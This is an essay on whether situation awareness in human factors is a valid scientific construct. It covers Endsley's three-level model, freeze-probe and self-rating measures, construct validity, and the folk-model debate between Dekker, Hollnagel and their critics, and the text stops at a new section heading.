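# Whether situation awareness is a valid scientific construct

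## What situation awareness means and how it is measured

Situation awareness is a term from human factors, the study of how people work with machines and other complex systems. It refers to how well a system's operator, such as a pilot, air traffic controller, driver or clinician, knows what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The term was rare in English print before the late 1980s, when the first research papers on it came out. *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models* (Stanton, Salmon and Walker) shows that its use then rose steeply. It now appears in accident investigations, requirements for military equipment and everyday speech.

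None of that makes it a sound scientific concept, as Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015) pointed out in *Situation awareness*, their introduction to a set of papers for and against it in the journal *Cognition, Technology & Work*. The dispute is about as old as the research. Nadine Sarter and David Woods called situation awareness critical but ill-defined in 1991. Mica Endsley, the researcher most closely associated with the term, published her model in 1995. In 2004 Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel classed it as one of their field's "folk models", common-sense explanations that name a problem without breaking it into measurable parts. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended it in 2008, and critics and defenders argued over it again in the 2015 papers. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, came out between 2019 and 2022, and a meta-review followed in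 2026.

In writing about AI models, "situational awareness" usually means a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, which is a different idea.

### Three levels of knowledge

Most researchers start from Endsley's 1988 definition. An operator has situation awareness to the extent that she perceives "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", comprehends what they mean, and can project their status in the near future. Endsley calls perception Level 1, comprehension Level 2 and projection Level 3.

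A driver in the middle lane of a motorway sees a car ahead in the slow lane indicating and closing on a lorry (perception). She understands that the car's driver is running out of room and wants to overtake (comprehension), and she expects the car to pull out in front of her within a few seconds (projection). A learner might see the same flashing light without understanding what the other driver wants or predicting what the car will do.

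*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023), a guide for people who test military equipment, applies the three levels to an air traffic controller who has to keep aircraft from colliding. At Level 1 the controller notices which aircraft are in the airspace and where they are. At Level 2 he works out where each one is going and how the weather affects it. At Level 3 he judges whether two of the paths will cross. Once an aircraft turns on his instruction, his picture of the airspace is out of date and the cycle starts again. A novice has to search for each item of information and piece the items together, while an expert takes in the few that matter almost at a glance. The expert is faster, but he may overlook something that contradicts his expectations, such as an aircraft whose type does not match the one on its flight strip.

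Good situation awareness requires knowing only the information that is relevant to the operator's goals. That information differs from job to job and from one task to the next.

Endsley uses "situation awareness" only for the knowledge an operator has, and "situation assessment" for the looking, listening, interpreting and checking by which the operator gets and updates it. Each affects the other, since what a controller already believes about the traffic directs where he looks next. But two controllers may scan the same screen in the same order and end up with different pictures of the traffic, or scan it quite differently and end up with the same one. A researcher who tracks a controller's eyes is therefore recording situation assessment and has to infer situation awareness. Usage in the field is less consistent than Endsley's. In 2015, Carsten and Vanderhaegen listed whether the concept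 describes a process or a product among the questions still open.

### Three ways to measure it

Before testers can measure an operator's knowledge, they have to decide which knowledge matters. The usual method is a goal-directed task analysis. Analysts interview experienced operators about their goals, list the decisions that each goal involves, and write down what an operator must perceive, understand and anticipate to make each decision. Testers base their questions on these requirements. The analysis takes a lot of time, and testers must repeat it for each role or system that nobody has analysed before.

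The best-known measure is Endsley's version of the freeze probe, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). While an operator works in a simulator, the experimenter halts the simulation at a moment she cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks her a set of factual questions. Because the displays are blank, she has to answer from what she knows. The simulation then resumes, and the experimenter later compares her answers with the simulator's record of the situation at the moment of the halt. According to *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, an undated description of the procedure, controllers always start by marking the position of every aircraft on a map of the sector.

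A simplified halt with five questions might go as follows. The aircraft and the figures are invented.

| Question | Level | True state | Answer | Accepted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is aircraft A? | 1 | Position in the simulator's record | 4 nautical miles off | Within 10 nautical miles | 1 |
| What is aircraft B's altitude? | 1 | 24,600 feet | 25,000 feet | Within 300 feet | 0 |
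| Is B climbing, level or descending? | 1 | Climbing | Climbing | Exact match | 1 |
| Which aircraft is departing from its instructions? | 2 | C | C | Exact match | 1 |
| Which two aircraft will come too close within five minutes if nobody acts? | 3 | A and D | None | Exact match | 0 |

The controller has three right answers out of five, or 60 percent. The breakdown by level is more informative than the total because it shows that he knows roughly where things are and has noticed the stray aircraft, but has missed the conflict that is about to develop. The total also depends on the altitude tolerance that the experimenter chose in advance. With a tolerance of 500 feet instead of 300, the same answers would score 80 percent.

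One halt provides too little data, because with five questions the score can only move in steps of 20 points. Suppose the experimenter halts the run six times and the controller gets 21 of 30 questions right. The score is then 70 percent, with a standard error of about 8 points (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 30) if the answers are independent. Answers about the same traffic scene are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

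The score is objective in that it does not depend on the operator's opinion of herself, but it still involves some judgement, as the last row of the table shows. The simulator records every position and altitude at the halt, but not the correct answer to a question about the next five minutes. In the procedure described for controllers, an experienced observer supplies that answer at each halt, standing in for someone with perfect knowledge of the situation. Halting a task may also change how people do it. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley reported two studies whose results indicated that the halts were not intrusive, although she was testing her own technique.

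A real-time probe questions people while the task keeps running and the displays stay on. Its standard form is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues introduced in 1995. A signal indicates that a question is waiting, and the controller accepts it when his workload allows. The experimenter then asks a question, such as which of two aircraft will reach the edge of the sector first, and records whether the answer is right and how long it took. Since the controller can look at the screen, accuracy alone would show little, so the main measure is the time taken to reach a correct answer. The reasoning is that someone with a good grasp of the situation either knows the answer already or knows exactly where to find it. This is a broader idea of knowledge than SAGAT's. A controller who looks up altitudes in a second when he needs them, rather than memorizing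 them, would do badly on a freeze probe but well on a real-time one.

Self-rating takes much less work to set up. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), an operator fills in a questionnaire after the task, rating how well she understood the situation, how much attention it demanded, and how much attention she had to give. The technique needs no simulator or job-specific questions, so the same form works for a tank crew and a control room. But nobody compares the ratings with the true state of the world, so an operator who never noticed an aircraft has no reason to mark herself down for it. She is also rating from memory, sometimes at the end of a long mission. The questionnaire is best understood as a record of how aware people feel they were, which may be worth knowing in itself.

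Testers also ask observers to rate an operator's awareness from what she does, or they measure behaviour such as how quickly she responds to an important event. Green and colleagues note that both methods capture behaviour that testers assume is related to awareness. Whichever method testers use for a new system, Green and colleagues recommend comparing operators' scores on the new equipment with scores on the equipment it will replace, because a score of 70 percent means little on its own.

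### What kind of thing the measures are supposed to measure

Researchers cannot observe situation awareness directly, so they infer it from answers, ratings and behaviour, as they do intelligence and anxiety. Psychologists call a theoretical quantity of this sort a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is still the standard account of how to justify one.

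They imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relation.) That is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. A psychologist who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat more over exams. Suppose that X also correlates 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense a person is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results fit anxiety better than ambition. Construct validity is the degree to which this kind of evidence supports the claim that a measure captures the thing it is named after.

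A set of linked claims, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, connects the evidence about a construct. These claims relate constructs to each other, constructs to things people can observe, and observable things to each other. A construct belongs in science only if at least part of its network involves something observable. For situation awareness, the network would consist roughly of these claims, each of which could be false: clearer displays and better training raise it, heavy workload can lower it, it raises the chance of a good decision, and operators who have more of it answer more probe questions correctly.

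Cronbach and Meehl allowed a construct to start out imprecise. Temperature began with the observation that some things feel hotter than others. People then found that a column of mercury expanded roughly in step with how hot things felt, that observers agreed on the reading, and that melting points measured this way were nearly constant. Eventually they trusted the thermometer over the sense of touch they had first used to check it. Situation awareness should therefore be judged by whether its measures have brought a similar gain in regularity, not by how vague the concept was at first.

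How much the evidence has to show depends on what researchers are claiming. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) distinguished intervening variables, which only summarize observations, from hypothetical constructs, which are entities or processes posited to exist beyond those observations. Electrical resistance is an intervening variable. To state a wire's resistance is only to say how much current a given voltage will drive through it, so if the voltages and currents are as stated, nothing else about the resistance could be false. Physicists also believe in electrons because of observations, but an electron is a hypothetical construct, and the claim that it exists could be false even if every observation held.

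Situation awareness could be an intervening variable or a hypothetical construct. As an intervening variable, it would be a convenient name for a pattern, for example that operators with clearer displays answer more probe questions correctly and that operators who answer more correctly make fewer errors. A critic could object only that the name is inconvenient or that the pattern does not hold. As a hypothetical construct, it would be a body of knowledge in the operator's head that causes her to decide well or badly. MacCorquodale and Meehl held such claims to a stricter standard. The claims should have some chance of being true, and they should fit the findings of neighbouring sciences, which here would include research on memory and attention.

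Researchers do not always say whether they use "situation awareness" to summarize observed behavior or to name something in the mind that affects behavior. Green and colleagues call it "an intervening variable between stimulus (situation) and response (behavior)", but they also adopt Endsley's description of it as an internal mental model of the environment. A mental model that shapes decisions is a hypothetical construct by the 1948 standard. Charles Billings came closer to the summary meaning in a 1995 definition, reproduced by Stanton and colleagues, which treats situation awareness as an abstraction in our minds that describes what we observe in people at work. Endsley's own account, in which knowledge feeds into decisions, makes the stronger claim, and most of the evidence has to support that claim.

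It is easy to confuse the two readings. MacCorquodale and Meehl's example was libido, which a psychoanalyst might introduce harmlessly as a name for a set of sexual needs. A few pages later, the analyst might write that libido flows, gets dammed up and turns into anxiety, and so explain symptoms by properties that nobody has argued for. An investigator could make the same mistake with "loss of situation awareness" by first using it to sum up what a crew had missed and then giving it as the reason they missed it.

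### Six tests

Six tests for situation awareness follow from this.

1. Researchers need a clear definition that they share. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes hostility that people keep down, Cronbach and Meehl observe, the evidence that persuades one of them that a test is valid will persuade the other that it is not. The table of definitions in the National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) suggests that this is a live problem. Alongside Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection it has a definition from 1988 that makes situation awareness an ability, namely the ability to envision where friendly and enemy forces are and soon will be. An ability may last for years, while knowledge of a traffic scene can be out of date in seconds.

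2. The measure has to be independent of the outcome that it is supposed to explain. If the only sign of poor awareness is the collision, poor awareness cannot explain the collision. Good awareness makes good performance more likely without guaranteeing it. Marilyn Adams, Yvette Tenney and Richard Pew pointed out in 1995 that a pilot may have good situation awareness and still fly badly for lack of motor skill, and that with automation in charge performance can be good when the pilot's awareness is minimal. Freeze probes meet this test in form, because the experimenter puts the questions before anyone knows how the run will end.

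3. Different measures of situation awareness should agree with each other. A low correlation between two of them is bad news, but it is ambiguous. By itself, Cronbach and Meehl warn, it cannot show whether the fault lies in one test, in the other or in the idea behind both.

4. Situation awareness has to be distinct from things that psychologists already measure, such as working memory. Cronbach and Meehl show how to put rough numbers on this by squaring correlations. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the same test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does call for some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the creative share is 36 percent. The truth would lie somewhere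 between 36 and 84 percent, which is a wide range, and more studies would narrow it.

5. Scores should predict how well people perform, and should add something to what other known predictors already provide. Success with very different kinds of outcome counts for more than repeated success with similar ones, because a rival explanation is less likely to fit them all.

6. It has to be possible for the evidence to go against the construct. When a prediction fails, a researcher can conclude that the test does not measure the construct, that the theory is wrong or that the experiment was a poor one. Cronbach and Meehl allow all three, and they allow researchers to repair the theory afterwards, provided that they check the repaired version against fresh data. They do not allow anyone to maintain the claim through one negative result after another. Few psychologists work to this standard in any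 area. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that researchers seldom use nomological networks to quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that for many popular measures it remains unknown.

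## The case that situation awareness is a folk concept

The charge that situation awareness is a folk model comes from Dekker and Hollnagel's (2004) *Human factors and folk models*, though the paper's main example is automation-induced complacency, the supposed tendency of operators to stop checking a machine because it has nearly always worked. Dekker and Hollnagel argued that human factors researchers are prone to adopt common-sense explanations and treat them as scientific models. They gave three marks of a folk model. It replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into smaller parts that can be measured. No observation can count against it. And people easily stretch it to cover situations far from the ones it was first about.

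Complacency might deserve all three complaints and situation awareness none of them, so each complaint needs a separate argument.

### One label for another

SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online reference work on aviation safety, lists the definitions of complacency that critics object to, including overconfidence, self-satisfaction, a low index of suspicion, an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state, and loss of situation awareness. Self-satisfaction is as hard for an investigator to identify in a controller's behaviour as complacency is. Defining complacency as self-satisfaction also doesn't explain how self-satisfaction arises, or how it would make the controller watch his screen less closely.

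The same complaint applies to an accident report that says "the crew lost situation awareness" without anything more specific. Endsley's model is less open to it, because the task analysis behind a freeze probe breaks down what the operator is supposed to know into dozens of questions whose answers testers can mark right or wrong.

It describes less of how he comes to know it. Take the controller in the invented halt described earlier, who did not realize that aircraft A and D would come too close within five minutes. In Endsley's terms, his projection failed. But he may never have looked at D, he may have looked and forgotten its altitude, or he may have known both altitudes and never compared them. A more visible symbol might fix the first problem but not the last, yet "failed projection" covers all three. Endsley could fairly answer that looking and comparing belong to situation assessment,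 not to situation awareness. That answer is consistent, but it means that a low score shows only where to start looking for an explanation.

Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, was just as suspicious of "decision making" and "diagnosis" as of situation awareness. He thought these terms cover a great deal of behaviour and are too easily mistaken for psychological insight. By that standard, much of the vocabulary of cognitive psychology is suspect, not just situation awareness. A broad term seems harmless as long as someone has studied the more specific processes it covers.

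### Immune to falsification

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a signal doesn't show whether an operator was complacent. An operator is complacent only if he checks an instrument less often than he should, given how fast it can change and what else he has to watch. To judge that, an investigator would need to know the best rate of checking, which nobody knows for most real jobs.

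A hypothetical case shows why the missed signal is poor evidence. A warning light stays on for 20 seconds. The operator has several other instruments to watch, so his best plan is to glance at the light every 30 seconds. A warning that comes on in the first 10 seconds after a glance will go out before the next one, so if warnings start at random moments, he will miss a third of them while doing his job as well as anyone could. SKYbrary also points out that whether he notices a signal depends on how clearly it stands out from the background and how much evidence he wants before he responds, and neither has to do with how often he looks.

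Researchers have since tried to supply the missing standard. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a flight simulation in which participants had several tasks and automation handled one of them. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks, so the researchers could calculate which way had the lowest penalty. It was the same however reliable the automation was. The researchers then applied the model to results from an earlier experiment. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently, but they improved over time. Complacency would presumably get worse as people learn to trust a machine, and the researchers concluded that it did not fit the pattern.

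This is awkward for both sides. The claim about complacency could be tested once somebody had defined good monitoring, so its earlier immunity to refutation came from how people had been using the idea. But when tested, the claim did badly, as a critic might have predicted. The result also depends on the penalties the researchers chose for the model.

Some claims about situation awareness can be refuted. If a manufacturer says that its new display improves awareness, testers can run a freeze probe with the old and new displays, and the new one may score the same or worse. The claim that "the crew lost situation awareness", written after a crash, can't be refuted in this way. Any fact the crew missed will count as evidence for it, and if they had noticed that fact, the investigator could have cited another. Dekker describes an investigator who goes straight from a pilot's underestimate of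 closing speed to a loss of situation awareness. Nobody else can check this conclusion because the investigator gives no steps linking the observation to the concept.

The theory as a whole falls somewhere between these cases. If probe scores fail to predict performance, a defender can blame the questions or the pilots' flying skill, and may be right. But Cronbach and Meehl's rule against explaining away one negative result after another applies here too. Researchers can address this problem by specifying the questions, the scoring and the predicted effect before they collect the data.

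Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the folk-model charge in 2008 by pointing to a large body of experiments. Roel van Winsen, a human factors researcher who had trained as an air traffic controller, and Dekker rejected this sort of evidence in 2015. They argued that a popular model creates demand for data about its own constructs and sets the criteria by which the data count as evidence, so a large number of results is no sign of scientific quality. They are right that the number of studies proves little, since workload and most other human factors constructs have been studied many times too. But the argument goes too far if it means that the results can never count against the model. Endsley's model influences which questions testers ask, but it does not determine how many of them operators get right, or whether the operators who do well on them go on to fly well.

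### Stretched too far

Laboratory research on complacency studied people who had several tasks at once and left one of them to a machine. The word is now used much more broadly. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, a consultancy's article on the use of the term in safety investigations, mentions a police helicopter accident in which the flight continued past opportunities to land as conditions got worse. It also mentions a Service Inquiry that criticized an organization's complacent approach to safety after a soldier died while parachuting for sport. An organization's approach to parachuting safety has little in common with how often a person checks an automated gauge, so experiments on gauge monitoring are not evidence about the organization.

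Situation awareness has spread at least as widely. *SA concept and assessment* traces the construct to military aviation and lists some of the fields researchers had applied it to within about two decades, including helicopter flying, anaesthesia and emergency management in firefighting. This spread is not a fault in itself, since a concept that worked in both fighter cockpits and operating theatres would be worth more than one that worked only in cockpits.

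It would be a mistake to apply evidence from one occupation to another just because the same term is used in both. Studies of pilots cannot settle whether anaesthetists with better awareness make fewer mistakes. Researchers who follow the standard method are partly protected from this mistake, because they have to repeat the task analysis for each new role and find out what an anaesthetist needs to know. But anyone can use the phrase in an accident report without doing that analysis. SKYbrary warns that people start to see things like complacency and loss of situational awareness everywhere. This is a fair criticism of loose usage but a weaker objection to the experiments.

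### Whether a common-sense origin matters

The word "folk" comes from the philosophy of mind. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want, such as saying that a woman took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Dekker and Hollnagel cite Stephen Stich's *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science: The Case Against Belief*, which argues that a mature science of the mind might have no use for beliefs as people ordinarily understand them. If even belief is in doubt, familiarity is hardly enough reason to accept situation awareness, a phrase that pilots used among themselves, as a scientific concept.

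Familiarity is not an objection to a concept either, and none of the three complaints is about where a concept came from. Scientists have kept many everyday terms. Temperature, as Cronbach and Meehl described, is one of them, though its meaning changed. In the 1760s the chemist Joseph Black showed that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer, so the ordinary notion of hotness had combined two different quantities, heat and temperature.

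Memory has a similar history. Henry Molaison, an American patient, could no longer form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror. He got steadily better over three days, though each day he had no recollection of having tried it before. Remembering an event and retaining a skill were evidently different things, which nobody could have learned by analysing the word "memory".

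Other terms did not last. In 1908 the psychologist William McDougall attributed fighting to an instinct of pugnacity. Psychologists went on to propose hundreds of instincts, but most eventually abandoned such explanations because the main evidence for each instinct was the behaviour it was supposed to explain. Hysteria is a less clear-cut case. American psychiatrists dropped the diagnosis in 1980 and divided its symptoms among narrower ones. Researchers also found that memory was several different things, but they kept the word as a general name for them.

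Unlike pugnacity, situation awareness has a definition with parts and several measures that do not depend on the behaviour they are meant to explain. It is harder to name a finding about it that would have surprised a fighter pilot in 1985. Its measures may yet diverge systematically, showing that knowing an altitude and knowing where to find it have different causes and effects. That would be the kind of progress Black and Milner made, even if it made the single term seem less useful.

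### The mind as a mirror of the world

A deeper objection would stand even if researchers met all three complaints. Dekker, Hummerdal and Smith (2010), in *Situation awareness: some remaining questions*, present it as a set of problems about consciousness: objectivism, normativism and elementarism. Objectivism here is the assumption that there is one true description of a situation against which anyone can check an operator's beliefs. Normativism is the further step of inferring from that description what the operator ought to have known. Elementarism is the idea that awareness consists of separate pieces, as the "elements in the environment" in Endsley's definition might suggest.

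Van Winsen and Dekker made this criticism of Endsley's 1995 model in particular. They traced the model to Descartes, who separated the mind from the material world in the seventeenth century. On this view, awareness is a more or less faithful copy in the mind of the world outside it. They argued that calling someone's awareness "complete" or "accurate" makes sense only on such a view. They also thought that the view leaves out how people work. A controller who arranges her flight strips so that a potential conflict stands out is doing part of her thinking with the strips. Endsley replied that a strip is not aware of anything, and that information the controller has not taken in is by definition not part of her situation awareness.

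Judging the accuracy of an operator's understanding of a situation requires a more accurate account to compare it with. In a simulator, that account comes from the computer's record and an experienced observer. After an accident, it comes from the investigator, who knows how things ended. Dekker illustrates what can go wrong with the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. Shortly before the crash, the aircraft had turned left towards the mountains. Boeing later listed the indications that would have revealed the turn, including a curved path on the map display, a course needle displaced to the right, about 16 degrees of bank on the attitude display, and moving heading indicators.

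Boeing's list shows what information was available, which Dekker insists is different from what two busy pilots could have been expected to notice. Some items on the list are themselves conditional. The curved path would have been there *if* a pilot had selected the map display, and the crew *may* have tuned a particular beacon. William James called the underlying mistake the psychologist's fallacy, in which an observer substitutes his own reality for that of the person he is studying.

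The objection about truth seems a weak argument against the construct. A pilot who believes a mountain is ten miles east of its actual position is wrong, and saying so does not commit anyone to Descartes' view of the mind. The objection about selection is much stronger. The world contains an unlimited number of facts, and people have to choose which ones an operator should have known. In an experiment, researchers choose them beforehand, after interviewing experienced operators, and a critic can inspect the list and dispute it. After an accident, people choose the facts knowing the outcome, so the ones that turned out to matter seem the obvious choice. Van Winsen and Dekker's complaint that courts have turned awareness into a duty applies to choices made after an accident.

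*Broken components versus broken systems*, a commentary on a later article by Dekker, comes from researchers who share much of his outlook. It argues that he tacitly assumes one approach to situation awareness, which inevitably leads him to question the whole concept. The researchers would agree with him if awareness were something that a faulty human component loses, but they prefer to treat it as a property of the whole system of people and equipment. Their view doesn't require one person's mind to mirror the world, but it leaves open how anyone would measure the system's awareness.

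### Recording performance instead

Dekker and Hollnagel suggested that human factors should put less emphasis on inferred and uncertain states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. They linked this to measurement, because a model's parameters specify what matters in performance and therefore what to record. If monitoring is modelled as sampling, for example, one parameter is the time between looks at an instrument, which an eye tracker can record. If a model specifies only "vigilance" or "awareness", researchers still have to decide what would count as a measurement.

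Dekker had already set out a five-step method for accident investigators. He did not apply all five steps to the Cali turn, but he quotes enough material to sketch such an analysis.

| Step | What the investigator might record |
|---|---|
| Lay out events in the pilots' own terms | 21:36:38: captain and first officer take four seconds to accept a straight-in landing on runway 19. Later: one pilot makes an entry in the flight computer without the other's approval. The aircraft turns left. |
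| Divide them into episodes | From the change of runway to the computer entry; from the entry to the first sign that either pilot doubts the aircraft's path |
| Reconstruct what the equipment showed | Bank angle and heading second by second; which display each pilot had selected |
| Identify goals, attention and knowledge | The first officer had said that they would have to "scramble to get down", so the descent was probably taking up attention |
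| Move to psychological concepts | For example, "attention to the descent delayed detection of the turn", with each part tied to an entry above |

Investigators are supposed to avoid connecting remarks just because they sound alike. The official report on the Cali accident cited both the exchange about runway 19 and the captain's request, more than ten minutes earlier, to keep the speed up in the descent as evidence of haste. Dekker objects that the fragments behind this argument come from over half an hour of flight, that each had its own context, and that the investigators constructed a single motive from them.

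This method is clearly better than stopping at "loss of situation awareness", but it may still depend on mental states. In the fourth step, the investigator asks what the pilots saw and how they interpreted it, which is close to asking about their situation awareness, and Dekker describes the aim as reconstructing an unfolding "mindset". Endsley could accept every row of the table and still classify the outcome as a failure of perception. The method's real contribution is a trail of evidence that another investigator can follow and dispute.

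Performance measures can also miss differences in what operators know when automation handles most of a task. If two supervisors are watching a machine that is running well, and one has lost track of what it is doing, their performance may be identical as long as neither has to act. A freeze probe could tell them apart before anything went wrong, while a record of their actions might not. This is probably the best reason to keep some measure of what operators know, however strong the critics' case against the way people use the term "situation awareness".

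The critics' approach has more obvious advantages in design. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) criticized the lists that designers use to divide work between people and machines according to what each does better. In practice, automating a task changes the rest of the job, and people have to adapt their skills and routines, but designers who use these lists assume the rest of the job will stay the same. Dekker and Woods thought it better to ask how to make people and machines get along together, which a designer can start to answer by watching people work.

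Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, give an example of what such observation can reveal. Anaesthetic teams had a new system for monitoring patients on cardiopulmonary bypass, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart and lungs. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled every channel, set the sensors to zero, assigned channels to a window with a fixed scale, and opened that window. Without this setup, the teams could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had to rebuild it every time. A designer who records those steps knows what to change without scoring anyone's awareness, but she still needs to know that the teams did all this to keep track of the patient's blood pressure.

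### The worker as imagined

The 2024 paper criticizes the wider habit of treating people as unreliable parts, and does not discuss situation awareness or folk models. Hollnagel and Dekker take the word "irony" from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 used it for a solution that makes the original problem bigger, and apply it to training, procedures, design and automation. They argue that all four are attempts to reduce the variability of human performance. Yet working conditions never quite match what designers imagined, and systems mostly function because people vary what they do to suit the actual conditions.

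In the formal part of their argument, they describe a machine as a finite automaton, which has a set of inputs, outputs and internal states, and two rules. Given the current state and the input, one rule determines the next state and the other determines the output. The machine can respond properly only to inputs that its designer has defined. Given any other input, it may do nothing, go to a default state, or misread the input and end up in a state that nobody anticipated. The last of these might happen with an autopilot that takes a number as an angle of descent in one mode and as a rate of descent in another. To avoid this, the user has to interpret the machine's output in one of the ways that the designer foresaw, so the designer has in effect assumed that the user is an automaton too.

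Hollnagel and Dekker call the person who fits these assumptions the "worker-as-imagined", who follows procedures most of the time and becomes creative when the procedures don't cover a situation. They would rather ask real workers what gets in their way and what is the stupidest thing their organization requires of them. The paper offers examples and argument but no new measurements, so it does not show that designers who ask such questions build safer systems.

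One of its examples nevertheless applies to the methods of situation awareness research. In the first of the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software that the pilots had never heard of pushed the nose down. A task analysis lists what experienced operators say they need to know. Before that crash, experienced 737 pilots could not have put the software on the list, and a crew could have correctly answered every question drawn from the list without knowing that the software existed.

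## The case that situation awareness is a sound scientific construct

A task analysis that leaves out an unknown piece of software gives testers an incomplete list of questions. Defenders of situation awareness can admit that fault in a measure without giving up the construct. *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2008), the main reply to Dekker and Hollnagel, defends all three constructs in its title as useful for understanding and predicting how people and machines perform together. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens were also defending their own work, since Dekker and Woods had mocked as "abracadabra" a framework they had proposed in 2000 for deciding what to automate.

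### Measures, models and boundaries

Parasuraman and colleagues described situation awareness as a "continuous diagnosis of the state of the dynamic world". Researchers can check the accuracy of that diagnosis against the true state. However, "diagnosis" can mean either an activity or its result, so the phrase blurs Endsley's distinction between situation assessment (the activity) and situation awareness (the result).

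They responded to the complaint that the term merely replaces one label with another by arguing that researchers can measure the construct through behaviour, physiology and operators' own ratings, and can supplement those measures with computational models. The measures alone don't answer the complaint, because attributing fights to an instinct of pugnacity, as McDougall did, would not explain them however accurately they were counted.

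Computational models come closer to an answer. One that Wickens helped develop weights each part of a cockpit by how conspicuous it is, how much effort it takes to look there, how often it changes and how much it matters to the task. The model uses these weights to predict how a pilot will divide his gaze. It treats his awareness as improving when he takes in correct information and fading when he is distracted or time passes. This is very close to what Dekker and Hollnagel asked for, because each parameter corresponds to something a researcher can record. A critic could object that such a model explains everything through attention and memory, and that "situation awareness" is only a name for its output. Situation awareness would then still be a respectable intervening variable, but that is less than Endsley claims for it.

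Parasuraman and colleagues denied that situation awareness is unfalsifiable and proposed a standard for theories in their field. A theory should specify the conditions under which it accounts for more or less of the variation in performance, and it should lead to design recommendations that people can test. The relation between awareness and workload shows how demanding this standard is. Heavy workload can lower an operator's awareness by leaving her less attention for events, but she can also raise her awareness by working harder, for instance by checking her instruments more often. A researcher who accepts either result after the fact has predicted nothing. He would meet the standard by stating beforehand, for example, that extra checking will help up to a certain traffic load and that awareness will fall above it.

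So the reply succeeds for claims that researchers state in this way, but not for verdicts that investigators write after a crash.

They insist that awareness is distinct from performance, which also bears on the complaint that people apply the term too broadly. If situation awareness is a diagnosis of a changing situation, a bad landing is not in itself a loss of situation awareness. But investigators can still use the term loosely despite this definition.

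Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, wrote that the 2008 paper had "thoroughly debunked" Dekker and Hollnagel's critique. They were answering Joost de Winter and Yke Bauke Eisma, who had used the critique as evidence that the whole discipline was fading. "Debunked" is too strong. The 2008 reply shows that situation awareness need not be a folk model, but many accident reports still use it as one.

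### Endsley's replies of 2015

By 2015 the debate had shifted to Endsley's model. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley reviewed the published criticisms of the model and argued that they rested on misunderstandings, several of which affect what would count as evidence for or against the construct.

Some critics took the three levels of situation awareness to be a fixed sequence, in which an operator has to perceive everything before comprehending it and comprehend everything before projecting what will happen next. Endsley denied this. An experienced controller may know that a certain afternoon flight always climbs at a certain point, and so expect a conflict before he has read the aircraft's altitude. He then uses that expectation to decide where to look.

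This is surely a better description of skilled work, but it removes a prediction. If the levels were strict stages, a controller who answered the Level 3 question correctly while getting the relevant Level 1 facts wrong would be evidence against the model. On Endsley's reading, he is using what he knows about the usual traffic, so his answers don't count against it. She could restore some of the prediction by saying who should show this pattern and when. For example, it should be more common among experts than novices, and it should produce errors on a day when the afternoon flight doesn't climb.

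Endsley argued that experts rely on both working memory, the small store that holds information in mind for immediate use, and long-term knowledge of how such situations usually develop. This knowledge lets them keep track of more than working memory alone could hold. According to Endsley, the idea that situation awareness depends entirely on working memory is another misunderstanding. If it were true, a freeze probe might be little more than a memory test.

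She also rejected the charge that the model is static, because it contains a feedback loop in which the operator's actions change the environment and the changed environment alters what the operator knows. Van Winsen and Dekker were unimpressed and compared this to the cybernetics of the 1950s. A loop in a diagram shows that awareness changes, but not how quickly an altitude that a controller read 30 seconds ago goes out of date. Computational models have to specify that rate, which makes them easier to prove wrong.

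Endsley's other reply that year, *Situation awareness: Operationally necessary and scientifically grounded*, directly answered Dekker's *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015). Dekker imagined a lawyer cross-examining a doctor whose patient had died. The lawyer gets the doctor to agree that accurate situation awareness is integral to optimal performance, and then to admit that he didn't know about a drug reaction the patient had suffered 18 years earlier in another state. According to Carsten and Vanderhaegen, Endsley argued that the construct is valid, distinct, backed by theory and useful for working out how to improve a system's design, and that using it does not imply blaming the operator.

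The two halves of her title need different evidence. Pilots need to know where the mountains are, and nobody in the dispute denies it, so some kind of knowledge is operationally necessary. That doesn't show that an operator's knowledge of mountains, fuel, weather and autopilot settings forms one quantity that a test can score. Conversely, a lawyer's misuse of the construct in court is not evidence that it fails in a simulator.

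### Wickens on choice, memory and prediction

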